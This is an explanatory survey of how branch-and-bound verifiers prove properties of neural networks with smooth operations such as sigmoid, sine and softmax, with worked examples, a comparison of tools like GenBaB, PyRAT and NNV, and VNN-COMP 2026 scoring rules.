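# Verifying neural networks with smooth operations: the benchmarks and how branch-and-bound verifiers performed on them

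## How branch-and-bound verifies a network with smooth operations

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a set. Testing checks one input at a time, and a network that passes a million tests may still fail on the next one. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, has to cover all the inputs in the set at once. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, networks that steer physical systems, and networks that plan the output of power stations.

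A network computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a fixed function, the activation function. One sum together with its activation is a neuron. Verification research has mostly studied the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph has two straight pieces, and most verifiers exploit that. The graph of a smooth operation has no straight pieces. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. GeLU is a rounded version of ReLU. Some networks use sine as their activation, and others, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models, multiply or divide two computed numbers.

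Many of the strongest verifiers use branch-and-bound for both ReLU and smooth operations. The verifier computes a quick, pessimistic estimate of the network's worst output. If the estimate is too pessimistic to determine whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and computes an estimate for each.

### The statement to prove

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the usual form of the problem in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Given a network f and a region C of inputs, a specification function s turns the network's outputs into one number, h(x) = s(f(x)), which is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. The task is to prove h(x) > 0 for every x in C. A requirement made of several linear inequalities can also be reduced to a single number by replacing each "and" with a minimum and each "or" with a maximum,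 as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

Image robustness is the standard example. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten classes a score and picks the class with the highest. For a photograph x₀ of a cat, let h(x) be the cat score minus the best score of any other class. Let C contain every image in which each colour value is within ε of its value in x₀. If h is positive on all of C, the network classifies every image in C as a cat. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. That allows up to 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The verifier treats C as a solid box, so a proof covers all of these images and every point between them.

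In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers every year since 2020, one such question is called an instance and consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool can verify the instance by proving the property, or falsify it by producing a counterexample, which is an input in C at which the property fails. Otherwise the instance is unsolved, for example because the tool ran out of time, crashed, or stopped early and returned "unknown" when its method could make no further progress. An unsolved instance is not evidence against the network, since the property may well be true.

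*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. This matters most for claimed proofs because they are hard to check, whereas anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, rounding errors aside. A complete verifier settles every instance, given enough time. The pessimistic estimate used in branch-and-bound is sound but incomplete on its own, and splitting is meant to make up for the incompleteness.

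### Enclosing a sigmoid between two lines

The estimate starts with a neuron's pre-activation interval, a range from l to u that always contains the input to its activation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) replaces the activation with two straight lines, one that stays below the curve over the whole interval and one that stays above it. This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation. It loses information because it allows every value between the lines, while the true value lies on the curve, but the rest of the calculation then involves only linear functions.

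For a sigmoid, the choice of bounding lines depends on where the interval lies. To the left of 0 the curve bends upwards, so the chord joining its two end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. To the right of 0 the curve bends downwards, so the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it. If the interval contains 0, the chord may cross the curve. In that case the lower line runs from the curve's right end point to a point on the left where it is tangent to the curve, and the upper line runs from the left end point to a tangent point on the right. If a tangent point would fall outside the interval, the chord is the bound instead.

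On the interval from −2 to 4, the lower line is 0.14539z + 0.40044. It touches the sigmoid near z = −1.54 and meets it again at the right end, (4, 0.98201). At z = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731 and the line is 0.546, a sizeable gap for a function that only ranges from 0 to 1. The lines would be closer to the curve on a narrower interval, and the rest of the method depends on this.

### From the lines to a bound on the output

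Bound propagation applies the lines layer by layer, backwards from the output. It first writes h as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on h, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer. The method repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain, which gives h(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in C, with fixed coefficients A and c.

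The smallest value of a linear function A·x + c on a box can be computed without search. If C allows each input to move by at most ε from its value in x₀, the bound is A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.

The verifier computes the pre-activation intervals with the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron as if it were an output and bounding it from below and above. Loose lines in an early layer therefore give wide intervals in the next, which make the lines there looser too. In a deep network, this looseness can compound and leave the final bound far below the true minimum.

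A very small network shows the size of the effect. It has one input x between −3 and 3 and two sigmoid neurons, and its output is

h(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1).

The output is a hump, highest in the middle, where h(0) is about 0.462, and lowest at the two ends. At x = 3 it is σ(4) − σ(2) = 0.9820 − 0.8808 = 0.1012, and x = −3 gives the same value by symmetry. So the property h(x) > 0.095 is true. (To put it in the standard form, subtract 0.095 from h.)

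The two pre-activations are p = x + 1 and q = x − 1, with intervals [−2, 4] and [−4, 2]. The crudest calculation subtracts the highest value of the second sigmoid, σ(2), from the lowest value of the first, σ(−2), which shows only that h is at least −0.76. This bound is useless because the two extremes would require x to be −3 and 3 at once.

The lines give a much better bound. The first sigmoid enters h with a plus sign, so it gets its lower line, 0.14539p + 0.40044. The second enters with a minus sign, so it gets its upper line, which by the symmetry of the sigmoid is 0.14539q + 0.59956. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.14539(p − q) − 0.19912. Since p − q is always 2, x drops out and the lower bound on h is 0.29078 − 0.19912, or about 0.0917. No other choice of one line per sigmoid gives a higher bound. This is still below 0.095, and the verifier cannot find a counterexample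 because none exists, so without splitting it can only return "unknown".

### What a split buys, for ReLU and for a curve

In the version of branch-and-bound that Bunel and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It takes one from the list, splits it, computes a lower bound on h for each part, and searches each part for an input where h is low. It drops any part with a positive lower bound, which cannot contain a counterexample, and returns the others to the list. The run ends when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when the search finds an input with h(x) ≤ 0, which refutes it. In practice, a time limit often ends the run first. The list can grow exponentially, so the verifier tightens its bounds after each split to slow that growth.

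The natural place to split a ReLU is 0. Before the split, a ReLU whose input z ranges over an interval [l, u] containing 0 is relaxed to a triangle whose upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). After the split, the ReLU equals 0 on the left branch and z on the right. Both are linear, so the neuron's relaxation error disappears, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out. One split per neuron is therefore enough. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of left and right branches, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that each combination leaves a linear problem that is easy to check. Real networks have too many combinations to enumerate, but the number is finite, so branch-and-bound on a ReLU network is complete in principle.

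Splitting a sigmoid's input interval in half leaves a curve on each half. A textbook estimate shows how much the split helps. On an interval of width w where the curve bends only one way, the gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is at most M·w²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.096, so the gap is at most about 0.012 on an interval of width 1 and 0.003 on an interval of width ½. Each halving cuts this bound to a quarter, but no number of halvings brings the gap to zero, so there is no finite list of cases to exhaust.

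Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so an algorithm exists, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. For networks with sigmoid or tanh, nobody knows whether there is an algorithm that always terminates with a correct answer. Isac and colleagues prove that this question is equivalent to one the logician Alfred Tarski posed, which has been open since the 1950s. Tarski asked whether a procedure can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on controllers built from such networks, notes that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven claim in number theory, is true.

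This need not prevent someone from verifying a particular network. If the minimum of h is clearly above 0, a fine enough division of the input region will prove it, because the bounds converge to the true values as the pieces shrink. If the minimum is clearly below 0, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. The hard case is a minimum at exactly 0, or so close to it that the difference has no practical meaning. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a version of the problem that removes this case by allowing a tolerance δ. The algorithm must answer correctly when some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and when every output stays more than 2δ away from it, and nothing is required in between. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GeLU and most other activations in use, even when no hidden layer has more than six neurons.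 The tolerance therefore puts smooth networks in the same complexity class as ReLU networks. In practice, whether a verifier solves an instance depends on how many splits it needs and how many it can make within the time limit.

### Splitting the input or splitting a neuron

Back to the small network and the property h > 0.095. Split the input region at x = 0 and recompute everything on each side. On the right half, x runs from 0 to 3, so p lies in [1, 4] and q in [−1, 2]. The first sigmoid now bends only one way, and its best lower line is the chord, 0.08365p + 0.64741. For the second, take the tangent at q = 2, which is 0.10499q + 0.67081. Subtracting gives

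h(x) ≥ 0.16524 − 0.02134x.

This is lowest at x = 3, where it equals 0.1012. The left half is the mirror image, so its minimum is the same. Both minimums are above 0.095, so one split is enough to prove the property, which was "unknown" before.

The bound matches the true minimum partly by luck, because h is smallest at the edge of the region and both lines touch their curves there. If the lowest point were in the interior, further splits would usually narrow the gap without closing it.

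Unlike the input splitting above, neuron splitting divides the pre-activation interval of one hidden neuron and leaves the input box unchanged. Suppose the verifier splits only the first neuron, at p = 1, and keeps the old interval [−4, 2] for q. In the half where p ≥ 1, the bound is again 0.1012. In the other half it stays at 0.0917, the same as before the split. There, p ≤ 1 means x ≤ 0, so q cannot exceed −1. But the upper line for the second sigmoid must still stay above the curve all the way to q = 2, and no choice of lines makes up for that. Shrinking the interval for q to [−4, −1] raises the bound in this half to 0.1012 as well.

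So a neuron split is much less useful if its effects don't reach other neurons. Verifiers can spread these effects in two ways. The first is to add the split condition to the bound propagation as an extra term with an adjustable weight, a Lagrange multiplier. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that without something like this, a neuron split may not tighten the bound at all, since plain propagation treats every neuron separately. In the small network the multiplier alone is not enough: even with x ≤ 0 in the calculation, the half with the stale interval remains at 0.0917. The second way is to recompute the other intervals after each split, which takes a lot of computation because each interval needs its own propagation. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing the intervals in only some of the layers is sometimes enough. Shi and colleagues recompute only the split neuron's interval and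 use the saved time for more splits.

Input splitting avoids these difficulties. A smaller input box narrows the intervals in every layer as soon as the verifier recomputes them. Input splits also never contradict each other, as neuron splits can. In the example, splitting both neurons at the points that correspond to x = 0 produces four combinations. Two of them contain no input other than x = 0, but the verifier may still spend time bounding them.

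Input splitting becomes impractical when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of each of d inputs once produces 2^d boxes, which is 32 for a controller with five inputs but 2^3072 for an image with 3,072 values. A verifier can halve only some of the inputs, but each input to an image network is one colour value of one pixel, and halving its range barely changes the output. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for such data. The work in neuron splitting depends instead on how many neurons have a relaxation loose enough to matter, and a good rule for choosing which of them to split can keep the number of splits small. As a rule of thumb, input splitting suits networks with a handful of inputs, and neuron splitting suits image classifiers and other networks with hundreds or thousands.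 *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that neuron splitting is typically used with piecewise-linear activations but has also worked with general ones.

### Multiplication, division and sine

The sigmoid is about the easiest smooth operation to handle, since it has one input and its curvature changes sign only once, at 0. A product xy has two inputs, so the verifier has to enclose it between two planes, and the gap between them depends on both intervals. At the centre of the box, the gap between the best planes of the standard kind is half the product of the two widths. With x and y both between −1 and 1, that gap is 2, as large as the whole range of the product. Halving the interval of x reduces it to 1, whereas one split on a sigmoid would reduce the worst gap to a quarter, and a product needs splits on both inputs to match that. An input to a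 product may also feed other operations. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step, the same stored number enters a multiplication and a tanh, so a single split changes two relaxations, and the best split point for one may be a poor one for the other. Division also has two inputs, and its planes become very steep as the interval of the denominator approaches 0; if the interval includes 0, no planes enclose the quotient. Sine has only one input, but its curvature changes sign repeatedly. When the pre-activation interval covers several periods, the relaxation is hardly better than the flat band from −1 to 1, and halving the interval leaves much the same band on each side. On shorter intervals, the choice of split point matters. In the published version of their paper, Shi and colleagues (2025) plot sine between −2 and 3, where splitting at 1.52, near the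 crest, gives the smallest total area between the lines. Splitting at the midpoint, 0.50, leaves a larger area.

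## Which verifiers accept smooth operations, and how each one works

To split a smooth operation, a verifier has to choose a neuron and a point at which to cut its interval, whereas a ReLU is always split at 0. Many tools can bound a few smooth operations with lines above and below, but far fewer split the neurons that feed them. The most general of these is GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won VNN-COMP every year since 2023 and whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on networks containing sigmoid, tanh, sine, GeLU, products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials.

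### GenBaB's pool of subproblems

GenBaB first runs one ordinary round of bound propagation and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it creates a pool of subproblems, each a full list of the network's pre-activation intervals. At first, the pool holds only the list from the first round.

GenBaB then follows the usual branch-and-bound loop. To split a neuron with interval [l, u] at a point p, it makes two copies of the list, with [l, p] for that neuron in one and [p, u] in the other. It processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and adjusts the number to the available memory.

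The copies inherit every other interval from their parent, and a Lagrange multiplier incorporates the split condition into the bound. The β in the tool's name refers to these multipliers, and the α to adjustable parameters in the bounding lines. In 2025 the team added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which works directly on the inherited intervals. According to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the step removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the intervals of hidden layers. The team says it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles at its target.

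GenBaB searches for split candidates among neurons rather than operations, so an LSTM's stored number counts as one candidate even though it feeds two operations. A search over operations would consider that number twice and would have to work out each time what else the split affects.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that GenBaB is complete for smooth operations. On an instance whose true minimum is exactly 0, its pool of unresolved subproblems would never empty.

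### Where to cut the interval

As in the sine example, GenBaB cuts where the total area between the lines on the two pieces is smallest, which need not be the midpoint. For an operation with one input, the quantity to minimise is

P(l, u, p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dz,

where the first pair of lines encloses the curve on [l, p] and the second pair encloses it on [p, u].

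The first sigmoid of the small network, with its input interval from −2 to 4, shows how much the choice of split point can matter. If each piece is bounded by the two lines with the least area between them, the total area is about 1.11 without a split. Splitting at 0, as is usual for ReLU, reduces it to 0.64, and splitting at the midpoint, 1, reduces it to 0.35. The best split, near 1.75, reduces it to 0.25. Although the curvature changes sign at 0, splitting there works poorly because it leaves a long piece from 0 to 4 on which the curve first climbs and then flattens.

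For a product, the area becomes a volume over the rectangle formed by the two input intervals. If a neuron feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their losses. It minimizes the loss by gradient descent or, when the operation has only one or two inputs, by trying a range of candidate points.

Doing this at every split would be slow, so GenBaB does it in advance. It goes through pairs (l, u) on a fine grid, computes the best cut for each and stores the results in a lookup table. During verification it finds the stored pair closest to the neuron's actual interval and uses that pair's cut. If the table gives no valid point, it falls back on the midpoint. Shi and colleagues report the time to build the table for each type of model:

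| Model | Time to build the table (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 49 |
| Tanh | 55 |
| GeLU | 82 |
| Sine | 112 |
| Vision transformer | 746 |
| LSTM | 761 |

They call this cost negligible because one table serves every instance on the same model. That holds for their experiments, which had up to 100 instances per model and 300 seconds for each. For someone verifying one instance on one LSTM, building the table could take longer than the verification.

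The area is also only a proxy for the bound on h. It includes the gaps on both sides of the curve, while the bound may need only one of the two lines. In the small network, the lower bound on h uses the first sigmoid's lower line but not its upper line. A table that accounted for this would need entries for each use of the neuron and could no longer work for every instance.

### Which neuron to split

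GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, using a score called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). Computing the true bound for both halves of every split would take 4,000 calculations in a network with 2,000 candidate neurons, all before the first split.

The score exploits the fact that only one interval changes. If GenBaB splits a neuron with input z, new lines are needed only for the operations that z feeds. The coefficients for everything between those operations and the output are already in storage. Starting from them, a short calculation gives, for each half of the split, a bound of the form

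h ≥ a·z + c.

BBPS now reuses two linear functions of the network's inputs that bound z from below and above, which the verifier already found while computing the pre-activation intervals in the first round. It substitutes one of them for z, depending on the sign of a, and takes the minimum over the input box. Ordinary bound propagation would instead go back through all the earlier layers.

Suppose the bound for one half is h ≥ 0.4z − 0.1, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the stored lower function is z ≥ 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.3. Substituting gives h ≥ 0.2x₁ − 0.08x₂ + 0.02, whose minimum is −0.26. A score that dropped the term 0.4z would be −0.1, which would make the split look better than it is. Shi and colleagues criticize BaBSR, an older score for ReLU networks, for stopping the propagation early and ignoring the remaining coefficients in this way.

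BBPS is itself an approximation, because the stored functions were computed before any split. A bad estimate slows verification but cannot produce a false proof, because GenBaB computes a proper bound after each split and drops a subproblem only if that bound verifies it.

### Adjustable planes for products and lines for sine

The lines themselves also leave room for choice. For a product xy with x between x₁ and x₂ and y between y₁ and y₂, two lower planes are equally tight on average:

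y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁ and y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂.

When x and y are both between −1 and 1, the two lower planes for their product are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Any weighted average of the two also lies below the product, and the equal-weight average is the constant −1. Shi and colleagues make the weight a parameter that the verifier adjusts by gradient steps to raise the final bound on h. The verifier adjusts the upper planes the same way. It tunes the planes because the best plane for the product alone may be a poor choice for the whole network.

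For sine, the tool first tests whether the chord between the interval's end points stays on one side of the curve. If it does, the tool uses the chord as the bound. Otherwise, it uses a tangent and adjusts the point of contact. On an interval with several crests or troughs, it shifts the end point back by whole periods and finds a starting tangent by binary search.

### VeriNet, Marabou and dReal

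Two earlier tools also refine their treatment of smooth operations, though only S-shaped ones. VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio published in 2020, applies branch-and-bound to sigmoid and tanh networks. It gets its bounds from a linear-programming solver, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Such a solver can take all the inequalities into account together, but Shi and colleagues cite work that found this approach less effective than bound propagation. VeriNet also needs FICO Xpress, a commercial solver that requires a licence for larger networks. Its vendor declined Shi and colleagues' request for an academic licence, so they could run VeriNet only on the smaller networks.

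Marabou, a verifier originally built for ReLU networks, gained support for sigmoids in 2022, when Wu and colleagues added a method based on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The solver starts with a loose enclosure of each sigmoid and looks for an assignment of values to all the neurons that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds. If there is one, the solver checks it against the real curve. An assignment that does not lie on the curve is spurious, so the solver tightens the enclosure around that point and tries again. Marabou therefore refines where a loose enclosure has already produced a spurious assignment, whereas GenBaB chooses splits by predicted gain. Shi and colleagues doubt one of the published counts for Marabou's method, which exceeds the upper bound set by a PGD attack. Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, although its team contributed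 a benchmark that combines ReLU and sigmoid.

dReal comes from a different tradition. It is a general solver for logical formulas over the real numbers, and it accepts exponentials, sines and tanh directly, without a special treatment of neural networks. It divides the box of possible variable values and uses interval arithmetic to discard the parts in which the formula cannot be true. For a network written as one formula in its inputs, this amounts to input splitting. An answer of "unsat" proves that no counterexample exists. The other possible answer, "δ-sat", means that a version of the problem loosened by a small tolerance δ has a solution, so the counterexample may be real or may come from the tolerance. In this weaker sense dReal is complete even for smooth functions. Like other input splitting, it becomes impractical for networks with many inputs. It did not enter either competition.

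### Zonotopes: PyRAT and CORA

For most of the competition's entrants, the available description is a short text by the developers, which Ladner and colleagues reprint for 2026. The soundness claims in these texts are the developers' own.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, carries a set of possible values through the network layer by layer. It describes the set as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. In the small network, x is 3e with e between −1 and 1, so the two pre-activations are p = 1 + 3e and q = −1 + 3e. Because p and q share the same e, the zonotope preserves the relation p − q = 2.

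A zonotope encloses a sigmoid between two parallel lines and represents the gap between them with a new unknown. With a slope of 0.14539, the lower line for the first sigmoid is the same as in the earlier calculation, and the bound on h is again 0.0917. The choice of slope affects the bound: the sigmoid's smallest slope on the interval, 0.0177, is also valid but gives −0.66.

PyRAT supports sigmoid and softmax, along with recurrent networks and transformers. On small problems it splits the inputs, and on larger ReLU networks it splits the ReLU neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers wrote in 2025 that its bounds are always sound and that it is complete for ReLU-based networks. The 2026 text drops the sentence about completeness and limits the claim of floating-point soundness to runs on a CPU. This matters because computers round numbers, so a bound just above 0 may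 be positive only because of rounding. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and splits inputs and neurons at the same time. The output depends on the same unknowns as the input, so requiring the output to be unsafe restricts those unknowns. CORA uses this restriction to shrink the region where counterexamples could lie, then repeats the calculation on the smaller region. The team does not list the activations CORA supports, but has entered it in benchmarks whose networks contain sigmoids. It has not entered the benchmarks with vision transformers or power-flow networks, where sines and products appear.

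### How PyRAT and NeuralSAT treat transformers

A transformer uses softmax to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The transformer then multiplies other computed numbers by these weights. A verifier can bound each of these steps separately, as GenBaB does, or bound the softmax as a single operation.

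PyRAT has its own zonotope enclosure for softmax. Its developers describe splits only on inputs and ReLU neurons, so apparently the tool can't split a neuron that feeds a softmax or a product. This matters more when a network has many inputs. Some image generators in the competition contain a vision transformer but have only five inputs, so splitting the inputs narrows every interval in the network, including those in front of the softmax. The competition's image classifiers with transformers have 3,072 inputs, so PyRAT has to rely mainly on the enclosure it computes before splitting and on any tightening from ReLU splits.

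NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, searches using conflict-driven clause learning, a method borrowed from programs that solve logical formulas. In a ReLU network, it represents each neuron whose sign is undecided with a yes-or-no variable for whether the neuron's input is positive. It assigns values to these variables one at a time and uses an abstraction of the network to test whether a counterexample could still exist. When a combination of values is impossible, it records the reason as a new logical clause, which rules out the same combination elsewhere in the search.

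A softmax has no natural yes-or-no variable, and the team's competition text does not explain what NeuralSAT uses instead. The tool entered every regular-track benchmark in 2025 and 2026, including the vision transformers in 2026. It may bound the smooth parts once and split only on the ReLU neurons. Its 2026 references include a paper by the same team on an abstract domain for large GPT models, so the team is working on the problem. The competition entry may not have benefited, because the 2026 report lists the same code version as for 2025.

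### Star sets: NNV, n2v and nnenum

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, represents sets of values as stars. A star is like a zonotope, except that arbitrary linear inequalities can constrain its variables. If a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive within a star, NNV can split the star in two and pass each part through the ReLU without error. This gives the exact set of outputs for a ReLU network, but the number of stars grows. A sigmoid turns a star into a set that is not a star, so NNV has to over-approximate the result.

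For each instance, NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally the exact analysis where possible. For large networks, it can also use conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to estimate a range that should contain the output with a chosen probability. The developers state that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. They also adapt the method to the benchmark, so a "verified" answer from NNV on a large network may be an estimate rather than a proof. The competition's rules award the same ten points to any correct claim that a property holds.

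The 2026 version, NNV3, extends the tool to graph neural networks, video classifiers, fairness properties and changes in a network's weights. The same group also entered n2v, a Python successor to NNV that needs no MATLAB licence. Like NNV, it combines star sets with conformal prediction.

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, uses star sets for ReLU networks and aims at complete verification of those. The 2026 changes reduce its memory use on convolutional layers and add some support for residual connections, which let a layer's input skip ahead. Neither brings it closer to smooth operations.

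### Tools that do not split

PRIMA, part of the verifier ERAN, accepts sigmoid and tanh but not sine or GeLU. It improves on single-neuron lines by enclosing several neurons together. In the small network, one line per sigmoid gives a lower bound of at best 0.0917. Both sigmoids depend on x and their values always move together, so the tightest joint enclosure of the pair would give the true minimum, 0.1012, without a split. PRIMA approximates such enclosures. ERAN's simpler method, DeepPoly, is close to the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN. The two are regarded as equivalent for ReLU but choose different lines for sigmoid and tanh, so their results differ there. PROVER, for recurrent networks, and DeepT, for transformers, are more specialised and also work without branch-and-bound.

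SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box, so it can accept any operation. It evaluates the network at evenly spread points (a Sobol sequence), then searches around the highest and lowest outputs for a violation. Any counterexample it finds is valid. If the outputs it has found rule out a violation, SobolBox reports that the property holds. Those outputs cover less than the true range, and Das calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The 2026 version has a stronger optimiser and an extra search around the extremes, which make missed counterexamples less likely but still don't prove that the property holds.

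### New entrants in 2026

The strongest newcomer, Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook, finished second. They built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming with a new GPU solver for branch-and-bound. They entered it in every benchmark, including those with smooth operations, but they mention adjustable lines only for ReLU.

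SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is a deliberately basic verifier. It runs a PGD attack, then bound propagation with fixed lines, then bound propagation with adjustable lines, and returns "unknown" if these fail. It uses auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, so its results on a smooth benchmark give a rough idea of how much the bounds can verify without splitting.

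The other three newcomers matter less for smooth networks. Bright supports only ReLU activations. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, entered the vision-transformer benchmark and one with sigmoids. It compares sample runs of the network with the bounds it computes to catch implementation errors. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, splits inputs and propagates only a lowest and a highest value through each layer, the crude calculation that gave −0.76 on the small network. Shriver calls this complete verification without restricting the claim to ReLU, but the difficulty with a minimum of exactly 0 also applies to Agate.

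The 2026 competition also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the language in which benchmark authors write properties. Version 1.0 could not express trigonometric functions, so the power-flow benchmark had to include its sines in the network itself. Version 2.0 allows nonlinear operations in the property and properties about several networks at once. PyRAT's team extended its tool to handle such properties. Other tools fell back on the old format when there was something they could not read. Even tools meant only for ReLU networks may in future have to handle smooth operations in the property.

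### What each tool supports

Where a team does not list the operations its tool supports, the table gives the benchmarks the team entered. Entering a benchmark shows that the team expected to solve some of its instances, perhaps only by finding a few counterexamples.

| Tool | Smooth operations | What it splits | Guarantee | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | Sigmoid, tanh, sine, GeLU, products, quotients, squares, roots, exponentials | Neurons feeding any nonlinear operation; inputs | Sound bounds; no completeness claim for smooth operations | 2026 entry |
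| VeriNet | Sigmoid, tanh | Neurons | Sound bounds from linear programs | 2020 paper |
| Marabou (Wu and colleagues) | Sigmoid | Refines the enclosure at spurious counterexamples | Sound by design; one published count in doubt | 2022 paper; no entry in 2025 or 2026 |
| dReal | Exponential, sine, tanh and others | Box of variables | "Unsat" is a proof; otherwise correct up to a tolerance δ | No entry in 2025 or 2026 |
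| PyRAT | Sigmoid, softmax; recurrent networks and transformers | Inputs; ReLU neurons | Sound, including rounding on a CPU; complete for ReLU by its 2025 description | 2026 entry |
| CORA | Entered benchmarks with sigmoid | Inputs and neurons | Sound enclosure | 2026 entry |
| NeuralSAT | Entered the whole regular track, with transformers and power flow | Yes-or-no cases for neurons | No completeness claim for smooth operations | 2026 entry, same code as in 2025 |
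| NNV | Entered the whole regular track | Stars at ReLU neurons | Exact for ReLU where feasible; partly only probabilistic | NNV3, 2026 |
| n2v | Entered all benchmarks | Stars at ReLU neurons | As for NNV | 2026, first entry |
| nnenum | None; built for ReLU | Stars at ReLU neurons | Complete for ReLU | 2026 entry |
| SobolBox | Any, as a black box | Nothing | Counterexamples reliable; "holds" answers unsound | 2026 entry |
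| PRIMA/ERAN | Sigmoid, tanh | Nothing | Sound, incomplete | 2022 paper |
| Vibecheck | Entered all benchmarks | Branch-and-bound; no details for smooth operations | No completeness claim for smooth operations | 2026, first entry |
| SuperSimple | Those of auto_LiRPA | Nothing | Sound bounds, incomplete | 2026, first entry |
| ACT | Entered benchmarks with sigmoid and softmax | Branch-and-bound; no details for smooth operations | Checks its own bounds against sample runs | 2026, first entry |
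| Agate | Entered benchmarks with sigmoid and sine | Inputs | Described as complete | 2026, first entry |
| Bright | None; ReLU only | Neurons | No claim for smooth operations | 2026, first entry |

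## Competition results on sigmoid, generative and transformer networks

VNN-COMP runs most of these tools on the same instances and on machines of equal cost, so its results allow a fairer comparison than the tools' own papers. Four of its benchmarks test smooth operations outside power grids and controllers. Dist-shift has sigmoids in an image generator; NN4Sys has them in networks for databases and video streaming; cGAN has image generators, some of which are transformers; and ViT has vision transformers that classify photographs. In 2026 the strongest tools solved all or nearly all instances in the first three, but the best credible result on ViT was 123 of 200.

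### What a competition score measures

A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets a time limit for each instance. The limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours. ViT has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, while cGAN has 21 with an average limit of about 17 minutes. The organisers do not enforce the cap strictly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the limits in 2026 totalled 11.5 hours for the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf and 15 hours for LinearizeNN, a set of controllers for taxiing aircraft.

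The organisers run every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, one has 32 cores and a 24 GB GPU, and one has 8 cores and a 16 GB GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 teams chose the 32-core machine. The organisers also time each tool on trivial networks and adjust the time limits for its start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT.

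A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns ten points. A timeout, an "unknown" or a crash earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Speed has earned no bonus since 2025. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight. One instance is therefore worth five points on cGAN, where the best tools solved 20 instances, but less than 0.1 on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so wrong answers can wipe out a tool's score on that benchmark but don't affect its scores on the others.

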